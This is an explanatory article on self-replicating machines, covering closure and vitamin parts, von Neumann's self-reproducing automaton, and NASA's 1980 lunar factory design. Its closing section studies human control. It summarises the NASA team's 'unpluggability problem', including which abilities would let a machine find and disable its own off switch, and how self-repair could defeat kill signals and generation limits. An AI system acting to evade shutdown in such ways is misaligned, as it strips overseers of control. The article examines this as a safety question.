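# Self-replicating machines, robots that build robots, and human control

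## Assembly, self-assembly and self-replication: what the terms mean

A self-replicating machine makes a working copy of itself. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, an account of the idea's early history, traces it to the late 1600s, when people arguing over Descartes's view of animals as machines used the notion of a breeding machine to make their opponents' position look absurd. The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of self-replication in the late 1940s. In 1980 a NASA study team designed a factory for the Moon that would build more factories, and makers of humanoid robots now use robots on their own production lines. Everything built so far depends on parts or materials from industries that people run.

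People care about self-replicating machines because of their potential for growth and its consequences for human control. A machine that copies itself, and whose copies do the same, can multiply quickly from a single machine. If AI systems directed the machines, and the machines also mined the ore and ran the power stations, production could in principle expand without human labour. People would then lose one of their simplest means of controlling technology, which is to stop it by no longer working on it. How near that prospect is depends a good deal on what a given machine copies and what people must supply first.

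### One arm builds another

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm sits on a bench beside trays holding all the finished parts for a second arm: segments, motors, bolts, cables and a controller. The first arm bolts the parts together, plugs in the controller, loads its own program into it and switches the new arm on.

This is assembly, the joining of finished parts. The arm does no fabrication, which means making the parts from material, for instance by cutting a segment from aluminium bar or winding a motor. Hofmeyr, who treats the living cell as a factory, uses "manufacture" for the two steps together.

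The arm's work is not self-assembly either, because in self-assembly separate parts join into a structure without an outside builder. The bolts in the tray would not join anything on their own. In *Self-Replicating Machines in Continuous Space with Virtual Physics*, Smith, Turney and Ewaschuk (2002) give the typical case as a set of components that drift in a liquid or gas until they settle into a stable arrangement. They also explain that self-assembly and self-replication can each occur without the other. Parts that join unaided may form something unlike what was there before, and a machine may copy itself under central control, as in von Neumann's designs, with no part moving of its own accord. Their own simulation combines the two. T-shaped particles float in a virtual liquid, and a chain of them attracts loose particles, holds them until they link into a second chain with the same pattern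 in mirror image, and then pushes the new chain away.

By one working definition, the arm replicates itself. The roboticists Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian, whose scheme *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes, count a robot as self-replicating if it assembles passive components into a working robot that is an exact copy of itself. But a trivial machine, which the book borrows from the NASA study, also meets this definition. A robot stands between two conveyor belts, one bringing robots that are 99.99 percent complete and lack only a fuse, the other bringing fuses. The robot makes duplicates of itself by inserting a fuse into each incoming robot, which counts as replication, although an observer would learn almost nothing from it.

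So calling a machine self-replicating means little unless we know what parts or materials it is given. *Self replicating machines and risk*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, gives rough numbers for an imagined molecular-scale factory. Joining ready-made blocks might take 10 percent of the functions of a factory that also makes the blocks. A machine that only joins blocks could therefore copy itself fairly easily, while a full factory able to copy all of its own equipment would need perhaps 100 times as much mechanism. These numbers are guesses about something nobody has built, but the full factory would surely need more mechanism. Another Foresight post, *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3*, finds that most published designs go to one of two extremes, either taking complex subsystems as their "raw material" or starting with materials from the ground and failing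 because of the complexity.

"Production loop" is a looser term that is useful for factories. It covers any case where machines help to make machines of the same kind, however much of the work people still do. The arm on the bench forms a production loop. So does an arm that drives four screws in a plant where people build arms. That second arm does not replicate itself, because no new arm would be made without the staff. An arm that welds car doors is not part of a production loop, because it does not help to make arms.

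### Butler's clover

*Self-Reproducing Machines* argues that "no system is truly self-reproducing", because copies always come from a suitable structure together with a suitable environment. DNA, for example, copies itself "only with the aid of a host of enzymes", as the researcher Tim Taylor writes in a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The environment also affects how well something reproduces. Snowshoe hares multiply well in a northern forest, badly in a desert and not at all in deep space.

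The hares come from *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009), which concludes that self-replication is a matter of degree. Its measure compares how many similar systems later exist in a setting that contains the system and in the same setting without it. In an empty room with full trays, a second arm will be built only if the first is there, so the first arm scores high. It scores low beside a crew of technicians who would have built arms anyway. The measure deliberately ignores how the work was divided between the machine and its environment. This suits a general theory but is poorly suited to the question of human control, because the fuse robot, alone with its two belts, would score very high.

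Samuel Butler addressed this difficulty in his 1872 novel "Erewhon". His traveller reaches a country that destroyed its advanced machines some five hundred years earlier, and he translates the treatise that set off the revolt. Its writer considers the objection that machines can never come alive because they have no reproductive system. He replies that any machine that can systematically produce another machine has one, and that nearly all the machines in use were made this way. To the further objection that people make the machines do this, he answers that insects do the same for plants. Red clover sets no seed unless a bumblebee visits it, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and he asks why people should not likewise be part of the machines' reproductive system.

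The objector also argues that machines do not make their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. The treatise answers that a butterfly does not lay butterflies either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, then a butterfly. The treatise also calls a steam engine "a city or society", each part of which has its own special breeders. *A Universal Framework* gives a puzzle that shows how a group of machines can replicate even if no member builds its own kind. A robot of type A can build only type B and can convert a B into a C, while a C can convert a B into an A. One A builds two Bs and converts one of them into a C, which then converts the other B into a second A.

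The comparison with clover is the weaker part of Butler's argument. The bee only carries pollen, while the clover holds the plan of the next clover and grows the seed out of soil, air and light. The people who built steam engines in 1872 did nearly all of the work and provided all of the direction. They kept the plans in their heads and drawing offices, dug the iron, and decided how many engines to build. Only machinery and people together reproduced in Butler's sense. People can also choose to stop the process by closing a factory, whereas bees cannot agree to let the clover die out.

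Butler's writer replies that humans also depend on machines, and that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Without any machines or any knowledge of how to build them, he says, humanity would be extinct in six weeks.

A modern dispute concerns the same point. The engineer Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, offers the factories of the United States as proof that a complete self-replicating system is possible, since together they can make more factories, "or where else did they come from?" Critics object that this system includes human beings and would die out with them. Freitas and Merkle reply that if medicine abolished ageing, people who had no children could run the factories indefinitely, but this only replaces one kind of dependence on people with another. They also hold that an economy which makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether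 it runs on its own or people operate it remotely. This is a reasonable definition, but it covers both systems that people control and systems that run on their own, and anyone worried about losing control needs to distinguish the two.

### Closure and vitamin parts

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and know-how that a replicating system supplies itself. Freitas and Merkle distinguish closure of matter, of energy and of information, the last of which covers control of the whole process. The NASA team of 1980 made closure an engineering target and asked whether its factory could make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. A system that can make every part may still make them too slowly.

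A self-replicating machine needs an outside supply of any parts it cannot make. These are called vitamin parts, after vitamin C, which most vertebrates make in their bodies but humans must get from food. For a factory in space, they would probably be light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Chips are the leading candidate, because the equipment that makes them may outweigh them by about 35,000 to one. Early studies of space manufacturing plants that did not copy themselves estimated closure, the share by mass that can be supplied locally, at 90 to 96 percent. At 96 percent, only one kilogram in 25 would have to come from Earth.

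A closure percentage is meaningful only if we know whether it is measured by number of parts, mass or value. Suppose a 10-tonne machine makes 95 percent of its own mass. The remaining half tonne is chips, motors and bearings, which must be supplied from outside and cost forty times as much per kilogram as the rest. The machine's closure is then 95 percent by mass but only about 32 percent by value.

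That half tonne also limits how fast the machines can multiply. If each machine builds one copy a year, their number doubles every year, so the doubling time is one year. With unlimited vitamin parts, a single machine, the seed of the system, becomes 2, then 4, 8 and 16, and ten doublings give 1,024. But if outside suppliers deliver 5 tonnes of vitamin parts a year, at half a tonne per machine, only 10 new machines can be built each year, however many are available to build them.

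| End of year | Machines with unlimited outside parts | Machines with 5 tonnes of outside parts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 26 |
| 7 | 128 | 46 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 |

The two populations are the same size for the first four years. After that, the unlimited one keeps doubling, while the other grows by the same number of machines each year. Saving the unused parts from the early years would raise the limited population's tenth-year total from 76 to 101 machines, but its growth would still become linear. In its tenth year, the unlimited population would need 256 tonnes of outside parts for that year's copies alone. Better closure raises the limit on growth without removing it. At 99 percent closure by mass, each machine needs 0.1 tonnes of outside parts, so the same 5 tonnes allow 50 new machines a year.

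The limit on growth goes away only if the machines can make the last parts themselves or if the supply of those parts grows as fast as the number of machines. In the second case, the suppliers' factories are part of the growing system, and any estimate of how fast an automated industry could double has to include them. Until then, whoever makes the vitamin parts can slow or stop the growth by withholding them, provided that nobody else will sell them.

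### Copying a program and copying a robot

A program that copies itself writes its instructions into another part of memory or onto another computer. Copying takes moments, and the copy works immediately and can copy itself in turn. Freitas and Merkle treat computer viruses as proof that an artificial system can supply all the information it needs to replicate. They add that the description of a replicating system is often shorter than a million bits, or about 125 kilobytes, which is smaller than a typical phone photo.

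Software can copy itself easily because the computer it needs already exists. Some writers would call a program a trivial replicator if it only invokes the operating system's copy command, since the operating system then does all the work. Copying a program also creates no new hardware, so the number of running copies is limited by the computers available. This limit hardly affects a small virus, but a program that needs a large, expensive computer for each running copy soon reaches it. After that, its numbers can grow only as fast as people build computers.

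A robot has no such host. Copying it takes metal, magnets, wiring, bearings and chips, and producing those takes mines, refineries and machine tools. Ford's River Rouge works outside Detroit, begun in 1918 on 1,100 acres, gives an idea of the scale. It took in ore, limestone, lumber, coal and rubber, moved them on a hundred miles of internal railway, and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit the plant with nearly 100 percent closure of parts for cars. But cars can't build anything, and copying River Rouge would have meant making its furnaces, presses and railway as well. A robot able to work in such a plant could at least help build the next one, which is why robots alarm people in a way that cars did not.

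### Five questions for every case

Claims about self-replicating machines range from a virus to a Moon base, and five questions make them comparable.

1. What is copied? It may be a whole machine, some of its parts, its program alone, or a group of machines that only together make up the set.
2. From what inputs? Finished modules, metal bar and raw ore are very different starting points, and a closure figure helps only if it comes with its unit: count, mass or value.
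3. Under whose direction? The arm on the bench follows its own program, but a person wrote the program and filled the trays. Elsewhere a person steers the robot throughout.
4. In how much time? The minutes that the arm spends bolting leave out the months that other factories spent on its motors.
5. Can the copy make a further copy? If it cannot, the first machine is an ordinary factory and the count goes 1, 2, 3, 4. It goes 1, 2, 4, 8 only if every copy can do what the original did and finds its own trays full.

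## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a car plant is more complicated than a car. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture to the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, von Neumann explained why this looks like a general law, even though living things are an exception. An automaton (a machine that acts by fixed rules) that can build another must somehow contain a complete description of it, plus the equipment to read the description and carry it out. The builder should therefore always be more complicated than what it builds, and machines that build machines should get simpler with each generation.

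Von Neumann looked for a solution in artificial machines because nobody understood organisms well enough. He started from Alan Turing's finding in the 1930s that one computing machine of fixed size can do the work of any other, even a much larger one, if it is given a description of the other machine on a tape. But Turing's machines only write marks on tape, and von Neumann wanted a machine that would build other machines.

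### A robot in a store of parts

Von Neumann first had to decide what counts as a part. Parts as capable as whole organisms would leave nothing to explain, which is the trouble with the robot that only inserts a fuse. Using atoms would turn the problem into one of chemistry. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966) proposes a compromise of about a dozen simple kinds of part, and he admitted that the choice was a matter of common sense. Arthur Burks, a philosopher who had worked with him on early computers, put the book together from 1949 lectures and an unfinished manuscript, and it appeared nine years after von Neumann's death.

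Burks also reconstructed a list of eight parts from three lectures that von Neumann gave to a small group of friends in June 1948. Four of the parts handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a part that welds, a part that cuts, and a muscle that contracts when it receives a pulse. To join two girders, the robot uses muscles to pull the chosen ends against a welding part, and the muscles relax after the weld forms. The robot floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of these parts and tests each one that bumps into it to identify it. For example, a muscle shortens when it receives a pulse, and a girder does not conduct the pulse.

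The tape is also made of girders, joined in a long chain. A joint with an extra girder sticking out stands for 1, and a bare joint stands for 0.

### One full cycle

The robot has three units. Constructor A reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts, which makes it a universal constructor. Copier B duplicates any description, whatever it describes. Controller C switches A and B on in the right order and cuts the finished product loose. Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the tape that describes a machine X, and he attached to the robot the tape that describes the robot itself, φ(A + B + C). In the 1949 lectures the cycle runs like this:

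1. C starts B, which uses up the tape and makes two identical tapes from it.
2. C starts A, which reads one of these tapes, uses it up, and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C ties the remaining tape to the new robot and cuts the two loose together.

The new robot has everything the first one had, so it can repeat the cycle. None of the three units can replicate itself alone, as von Neumann pointed out, but together they can.

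The first robot, however, has lost its tape. Burks notes that if B makes three tapes instead of two, the parent can keep one. With two tapes, only one robot at a time can build, whereas with three the number of robots able to build doubles (1, 2, 4, 8) for as long as the parts last. In the 1948 version, A builds first, B then copies the tape for the new robot, and the parent keeps the original.

### Why the tape has two uses

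Constructor A follows the tape as instructions, while copier B duplicates it without interpreting it. Without B, A would have to build the offspring's tape as well as its body, so the tape would have to describe itself. It would need to contain a description of that description, then a description of that one, and so on without end.

A later version of the design, drawn on a grid of cells, shows how large the difficulty is. To describe a machine that fills a rectangle of α by β cells, von Neumann needed one number for each cell, six more for the rectangle's size and position, and a punctuation mark after every number. The description therefore takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells of tape. A machine of 10,000 cells needs a tape of at least 20,012 cells, which cannot fit inside the machine.

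The copier stops the regress because it needs no description of the tape. It copies the tape one mark at a time, and a small copier can duplicate a tape of any length. So the tape has to describe only A, B and C.

Von Neumann's design avoids circularity even though the tape describes a machine whose job includes copying the tape. He first specified A, B and C so that they would work for any machine X, and only then chose A + B + C as X. The three units are therefore complete before anyone writes the tape that describes them, and attaching the tape does not alter them.

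Von Neumann's robot copies itself from a description on a tape instead of examining its own body. In 1949 he thought self-inspection would merely be awkward, since the parts of a machine connect in all directions and it is hard to keep track of which ones the inspector has already listed. By 1952 he had a better reason for using a tape. To find out what state a part is in, the inspector must send it a signal, and a working machine reacts to signals, so the inspection would change what it was meant to record. Reading a tape avoids this problem because the tape stays as it is. He also suspected that copying a machine without a description would lead to logical paradoxes, though he did not prove it.

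Programmers use the same trick to write a "quine", a program that prints its own text. Here is one in the language Python:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text between the quotation marks corresponds to the tape. The last command uses it both as a template and as the text that fills the template's gap, marked `%r`. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) derives both the quine and the automaton from the logician Stephen Kleene's theorem that, for any computable way of altering programs, some program behaves exactly like its own altered version. The theorem is enough to prove that programs can reproduce themselves. For machines that build, the proof also requires that a universal constructor be possible, and the robot among the girders was too loosely specified to show that.

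### From girders to cells

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the store of parts with a grid. In this second version, a cellular automaton, space is an endless sheet of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, every cell takes a new state that depends only on its own state and those of its four neighbours, and the same rule applies to every cell. One state is blank. Sixteen act as wires that carry pulses up, down, left or right, four act as junctions that join and split pulses, and eight are brief stages that a blank cell passes through as it becomes a wire or a junction.

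A machine in this world is a pattern of cell states. It stays in place because moving a pattern across the grid would be about as complicated as replicating it. To build, it extends an arm of wire cells into blank territory and sends coded pulses along it. For instance, four pulses in a row turn the blank cell at the tip into a junction. In Burks's procedure, the arm reaches along two rows, fills them in as it pulls back, and then moves on to the next two. The tape specifies the state of each cell. The new machine stays inactive during construction because pulses from a half-finished machine could wreck the work. When it is complete, the arm sends it a single starting pulse and withdraws.

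Von Neumann began this manuscript in the autumn of 1952 and stopped work on it the following year. Burks had to correct errors in it, some of which required considerable redesign, and outline the missing units. Freitas and Merkle call von Neumann's account of the robot "very informal". The rigorous result is therefore the cellular version, and Burks deserves a good part of the credit for it. E. F. Codd later designed a universal constructor for cells with only 8 states and the same four neighbours, so the result does not depend on von Neumann's elaborate rules.

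For decades nobody had a complete design that could run. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published one in 1995, using 32 states instead of the original 29 to make the wiring easier. The machine takes up 6,329 cells and its tape another 145,315. One replication takes about 63 billion ticks, which would have taken two years on a simulator running at 1,000 ticks a second, and the designers had not seen the machine replicate when they published it. In 2008 William Buckley produced a replicator that used only the original 29 states, with a tape of almost 295,000 cells. By then better software had cut the simulation time to minutes.

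The grid also limits population growth. Von Neumann noted that the cells around a machine must be blank, and he sketched arithmetic rules for placing offspring so that they would never collide. But a signal crosses at most one cell per tick, so all the descendants of one machine must lie within an area that grows with the square of the elapsed time. The population may double at a steady rate for a while, but whatever the machines' design, it cannot keep doing so without running out of space.

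### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum size can build only things simpler than themselves. Above that size, a machine can build its equal or something more complicated, and the process "can become explosive". He said he had no good estimate of the minimum, but guessed that it would be in the millions of parts if the parts were as simple as his girders and muscles.

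The guess is hard to check. The machines of 1995 and 2008 have roughly 152,000 and 313,000 cells, including their tapes, but a cell isn't equivalent to a mechanical part such as a girder. Von Neumann also had no proper definition of complexity, which he called "complication" and took to mean roughly how much a thing is able to do. He expected a definition to come only after people had studied worked examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton. But the fuse robot and the chains of T-shaped particles also replicate, with very little machinery, so replication alone doesn't require much complexity. A machine does need to be complicated to build whatever its tape describes.

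Such a machine can build something more complicated than itself because the extra complexity comes from the tape. Von Neumann said that constructor A can stay the same size while it builds ever larger things, so long as the instructions get longer. His result removes a logical barrier to growing complexity, but someone or something still has to write the longer tape.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a similar threshold applies to AI systems that improve themselves, and that such a system must be able to simulate its own workings before its improvements can keep building on each other. They argue by analogy and do not derive the conjecture from von Neumann's result.

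### How changes are inherited

Random change is one possible source of new instructions. Von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which plays no part in replication and could be any tool. A robot with the tape φ(A + B + C + D) builds offspring that have D and carry the same tape. The effect of a random change then depends on which part of the tape it alters.

| Place of the change | Usual effect |
|---|---|
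| Unit A, B or C | The robot fails to complete a copy |
| Unit D | The robot's own tool changes, but its offspring get the original D |
| Description of A, B or C on the tape | The offspring cannot replicate |
| Description of D on the tape | The offspring replicate and pass on an altered D |

Only a change to the description of D can spread through later generations. Damage to the robot's own D is not passed on, because A builds from the tape and does not copy the parent's body. A designer who wants every generation to be identical must therefore, above all, protect the tape from copying errors.

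Von Neumann made this kind of inheritance part of what he meant by self-reproduction. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that he wanted to exclude growing crystals, which also multiply their own pattern, and that he valued evolution as a way of getting complicated automata that could solve real problems. Evolution also requires some variants to leave more descendants than others, but von Neumann made only a few remarks on this, about machines that compete for space. He could not say what would make one automaton more efficient than another. His scheme permits evolution, but the cellular machines are so fragile that almost any random change destroys them, so they are unlikely to evolve much.

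### The comparison with DNA

In his 1948 talk, von Neumann compared his tape to a gene and described copier B as performing the basic act of reproduction, the duplication of the genetic material. Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty had shown in 1944 that DNA carries hereditary traits in bacteria, but James Watson and Francis Crick did not publish its structure until 1953, and biologists did not decipher the genetic code until the 1960s.

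Cells divide the work this way. Enzymes copy DNA regardless of what it encodes, while other machinery, including the ribosomes, uses it to make proteins. This was not obvious at the time. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote that chromosomes were the architect's plan and the builder's craft in one. The biologist Sydney Brenner, quoted in the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, says this is wrong because the code contains "only a description of the executive function, not the function itself".

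Von Neumann had worked out a division of labour that any machine of his kind would need, and biologists later found it in cells by experiment. He did not predict the chemistry, and he recognised that the comparison was imperfect, because his tape lists every part, whereas he thought a natural gene probably gives only general cues. Cells also reproduce by growing and dividing, so each daughter cell inherits machinery that is already running, while his automaton builds its successor from parts and then switches it on.

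### What he left out

Von Neumann said that by starting from ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. In terms of closure, once the robot has its tape, it supplies all of its own know-how but none of its parts, so every girder and muscle is a vitamin part. The cellular machine needs no parts, but only because the grid provides working cells wherever they are needed. Engineers have since made small robots that assemble copies of themselves from prefabricated modules, but those robots also need someone else to make the modules.

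Von Neumann also left out energy, intending to add a battery to the parts list later. His theory gives no doubling time for a real machine, and his well-known model of economic growth is separate work.

In the discussion after the 1948 lecture, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked about machines that could replace their own damaged parts. Von Neumann had no doubt that people could design them, but he saw materials as the obstacle because metal, unlike injured tissue, does not tend to restore itself.

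Errors are a harder problem, because a replicator has to get so many steps right. Each replication of the 1995 machine involves some 10 million billion updates of individual cells. If one update in a million billion went wrong, about ten cells would be in error during every replication, and a single bad cell in the wrong place could ruin the copy. Von Neumann calculated how redundancy could reduce errors in computers. A machine that errs once in 10 billion operations will make about 100 mistakes in a task of a trillion. Three such machines that compare results after every operation and follow the majority will fail in only about one task in 33 million. His later work, which *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) reviews, dealt with the general problem of building reliable automata from unreliable components. Redundancy requires a good deal of extra machinery, which a replicator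 would also have to copy.

The proof therefore refutes one objection to self-replicating machines, that a machine can never build its equal. It is not evidence that a factory could make its own motors and chips from ore, do so quickly, or keep running without people to repair it. Those are engineering questions, which belong to the half of the problem that von Neumann set aside, and anyone who wants to build such a factory has to solve them.

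## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

According to Freitas and Merkle, the mathematician Edward Moore was the first to suggest a practical use for self-replicating machines. Von Neumann's robot used a store of ready-made parts, but the machine in Moore's *Artificial Living Plants* (1956) would make its own parts from materials on a beach. It would take magnesium and chlorine from seawater, nitrogen and oxygen from the air, and silicon and possibly iron and aluminium from the sand. Powered by sunlight, it would turn these into wires, gears, pipes and tanks, and then assemble a copy of itself. People would harvest the machines for materials such as magnesium, as they harvest cotton plants for fibre.

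Moore judged designs by how quickly a population of machines would double. He thought a doubling time of six months or a year would be very successful, but a machine that doubled no faster than money at compound interest would be a poor investment. With one doubling a year, a single machine would become more than a billion in 30 years. The need to double quickly favoured small or thin machines, because the energy needed to make a machine rises with its mass, while the sunlight it collects rises only with its area. It also favoured using few materials and simple processes, even wasteful ones.

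Moore thought von Neumann had solved the main problem of logic and that the chemistry would be the hardest part. He guessed that the design would take five or ten years and $50 million to $75 million if known chemistry was enough. If it wasn't, the design might take decades and several times as much money. He also wanted the machines to copy themselves exactly, so that they wouldn't pick up undesirable traits, and he saw a need for international controls because unchecked machines would soon fill the oceans and the continents.

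### Two designs for the Moon

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a ten-week summer study that NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held in California in 1980. A self-replicating lunar factory was one of four missions the study considered. The factory's designers wanted it to replicate because any factory on the Moon would eventually wear out or use up the ore around it, and sending people to rebuild it would be expensive and dangerous.

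The team produced two designs. In one, by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, a complete factory builds three copies of itself and then switches to making other products. Its copies do the same, and after three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. Each might need gigawatts of power, and the design assumed tens of square kilometres of solar cells. The other design, the growing factory, starts as a much smaller seed and expands outward until it reaches the size people want. The team estimated the equipment for this second design in more detail, and the figures below are for it.

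### How the growing factory works

A 100-tonne seed lands at a site already mapped from orbit. Its robots put up temporary solar panels and three radio beacons to navigate by, then level the ground. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight and let it set into slabs of basalt, which form the factory floor. Unpacking and paving take one working year, and the finished seed is a disc 120 metres across.

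Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, dig soil from a circular pit around the disc. The chemical plant sorts the soil into minerals with an electric field and then uses hydrofluoric acid to extract the elements the factory needs. The robots tip the waste back along the inner edge of the pit, where the factory can expand onto it.

In the fabrication section, a casting robot makes moulds, furnaces melt metal and basalt to fill them, and lasers finish the parts that must fit closely. Assembly robots join the parts and check the result. Mobile robots then carry the new machinery to the rim and install it, or use it for repairs. A canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the ground supplies power. The central computer sits partly below ground, which protects it from radiation.

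| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) | Estimated power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 | not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22 | supplies the rest |

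The totals range from 63 to 146 tonnes and from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, and the team used 100 tonnes and 1.7 megawatts as nominal values. The low total is certainly too low, because it includes only 137 kilograms for the whole fabrication section, while the team put the equipment for making electronics alone at 3 tonnes. The team also estimated that a description of the seed and its site would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card today.

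The team chose its two most important numbers, a 100-tonne seed and a one-year doubling time, before doing these sums. One hundred tonnes was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, it lay between earlier estimates for other systems, and NASA's former administrator Robert Frosch had already used the figure in public. A much smaller seed would also have been difficult, because an acid plant needs a mass of about a tonne to work efficiently. The team then assumed that the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components, enough for a full copy, in one working year, and estimated the equipment this would take. If these crude estimates are right, a one-year doubling time is roughly consistent with a 100-tonne seed, but the team did not derive that time from tests of any machine.

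### The growth schedule

Setup takes the first working year, and growth starts in the second. Each working year takes two calendar years in the schedule, presumably because the solar cells produce no power during the two-week lunar night.

| Working years | Calendar years | Units, simple doubling | Output (tonnes a year) | Units, fast growth | Output (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
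| 5 | 10 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1.2 million |
| 18 | 36 | 131,072 | 13.1 million | 36.9 million | 3.7 billion |

Suppose one unit needs a year to build another. If each unit builds its own copy alone, the population doubles every year. It grows faster if all the units work together on the next one. A thousand units would then need about nine hours to build another, and each new unit would join the work at once. The population would multiply by about 2.7 each year instead of 2.

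The study claims an output of about a million tonnes a year after only ten working years, which equal 20 calendar years. This depends on fast growth, and simple doubling would give one twenty-fourth of the output. The fast schedule is too optimistic even by the study's own logic. It has one unit becoming four during the second working year, but one unit could grow to only 2.7 even if every new part went to work as soon as the factory made it.

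Space would eventually run out as well. About three billion seeds would cover the entire Moon, and the fast schedule would reach that number after about 22 working years. Growth could slow long before then, because a unit surrounded by others has nowhere to put a copy. The team proposed leaving channels through the factory so that the inner units could send material to the edge.

### Closure as a calculation

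The team treated closure as something engineers could calculate. For parts, the designers would list every part in the factory and add machines to make any the factory couldn't already produce. Those machines would have parts of their own, which might need still more machines. The list stays finite only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. At an average of 0.5, the final list is twice as long as the first, and at 0.9 it is ten times as long.

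Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued that the list must end, because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, which can be made with a finite number of operations. This is true but not very helpful, since the finite set might be as large as the Earth's whole industry. The team admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on the same problem, stresses that full closure requires the factory to make all its tools as well as all its components.

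For raw materials, the team had actual numbers. For each chemical element *n*, it calculated

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished factory by mass, I is its share of the lunar soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93 percent. R is then the number of kilograms of soil the plant must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of factory. Since the plant can extract one element after another from the same soil, the element with the highest R determines how much soil it needs in total.

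Suppose a machine is 10 percent aluminium and 1 percent copper. Lunar soil is 6.8 percent aluminium, so 1.6 kilograms of soil provide enough aluminium for a kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million of the soil, so getting enough of it takes about 750 kilograms. A plant that processes just 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine gets about 1 percent of the copper it needs. If every other element is common enough, closure is still 99 percent by mass, but reaching 100 percent requires digging and treating 75 times as much soil.

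The team found the same pattern in three realistic cases. A factory with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory for full closure. A simpler mix of 28 elements, based on average use of minerals other than fuels, would need 1,631. The team's own design used only 18 elements and would need 45, or 4,500 tonnes of soil for a 100-tonne copy. All three would reach 90 percent closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest, and that anyone who wanted full closure should design the factory around the elements abundant at its site.

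These percentages cover only chemical elements, which are much easier to obtain than the parts made from them. A factory with tonnes of pure silicon still can't make a computer chip without a chip plant. Vitamin parts such as chips weigh so little that leaving them out hardly changes closure by mass, yet the factory can't replicate without them.

### Could people switch it off?

The team designed for full autonomy partly because it was the harder technical problem. It accepted that people on Earth could instead steer the machines by teleoperation or supervise a computer that handled routine work, and that people could even live in the factory. Freitas and Merkle see the teleoperated version as a partial forerunner of the "broadcast architecture" in nanotechnology, where replicating machines receive their instructions from outside. Such machines depend on people for information even if they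 make all their own parts.

The team proposed two main controls for an autonomous factory. The factory's program could count generations and end replication after a set number. People on Earth could also send a signal that cut the main power to one factory, a group of them, or all of them. Stopping factories this way should be easier than stopping a living population, because a factory gets its power from a central supply, whereas every cell in an organism produces its own.

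The team worried more about smaller machines, weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, because people might lose control of a large population. It suggested machines that become infertile when crowded, and predator machines that take other machines apart. The team argued that a steadily growing supply of predators could control exponentially growing prey if destruction was much faster than replication. But each predator can dismantle only a limited number of machines a day, so this works only if the predators start early.

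Another idea was to sell "mule" factories that lacked some step or piece of software needed for replication. The team expected a black market in kits that supplied whatever was missing.

None of these controls would be reliable if the factory could repair and reprogram itself, because it might then rewrite a rule or rewire a switch. Designers could leave the switch out of the factory's stored description of itself, but the factory might still find it by inspection. Von Neumann had doubted that self-inspection would work, but in the 1970s the researcher Richard Laing produced logical designs for machines that replicate by inspecting themselves.

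The team called this the "unpluggability problem" and asked what kind of machine would be the simplest that could find and disable its own off switch. It reached no firm answer but concluded that such a machine would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and rebuilding its own hardware. A machine missing any of these probably could not stop people from switching it off. But a factory that maintains itself for years without people would need some version of the last three to do its job.

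Another difficulty was that people may depend on machines too much to switch them off, even if the switch works. The team asked whether Americans could unplug all their computers, or the Social Security Administration, and thought it would be difficult or impossible.

The team also saw that copying errors could change the machines' behaviour over time. If one machine began to replicate at the expense of its other tasks, its descendants would inherit the change and might soon outnumber the rest. This could happen without anyone programming the machines to put replication first. Moore's rule of exact copying would prevent it only while the machines made no copying errors.

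### Why it was not built

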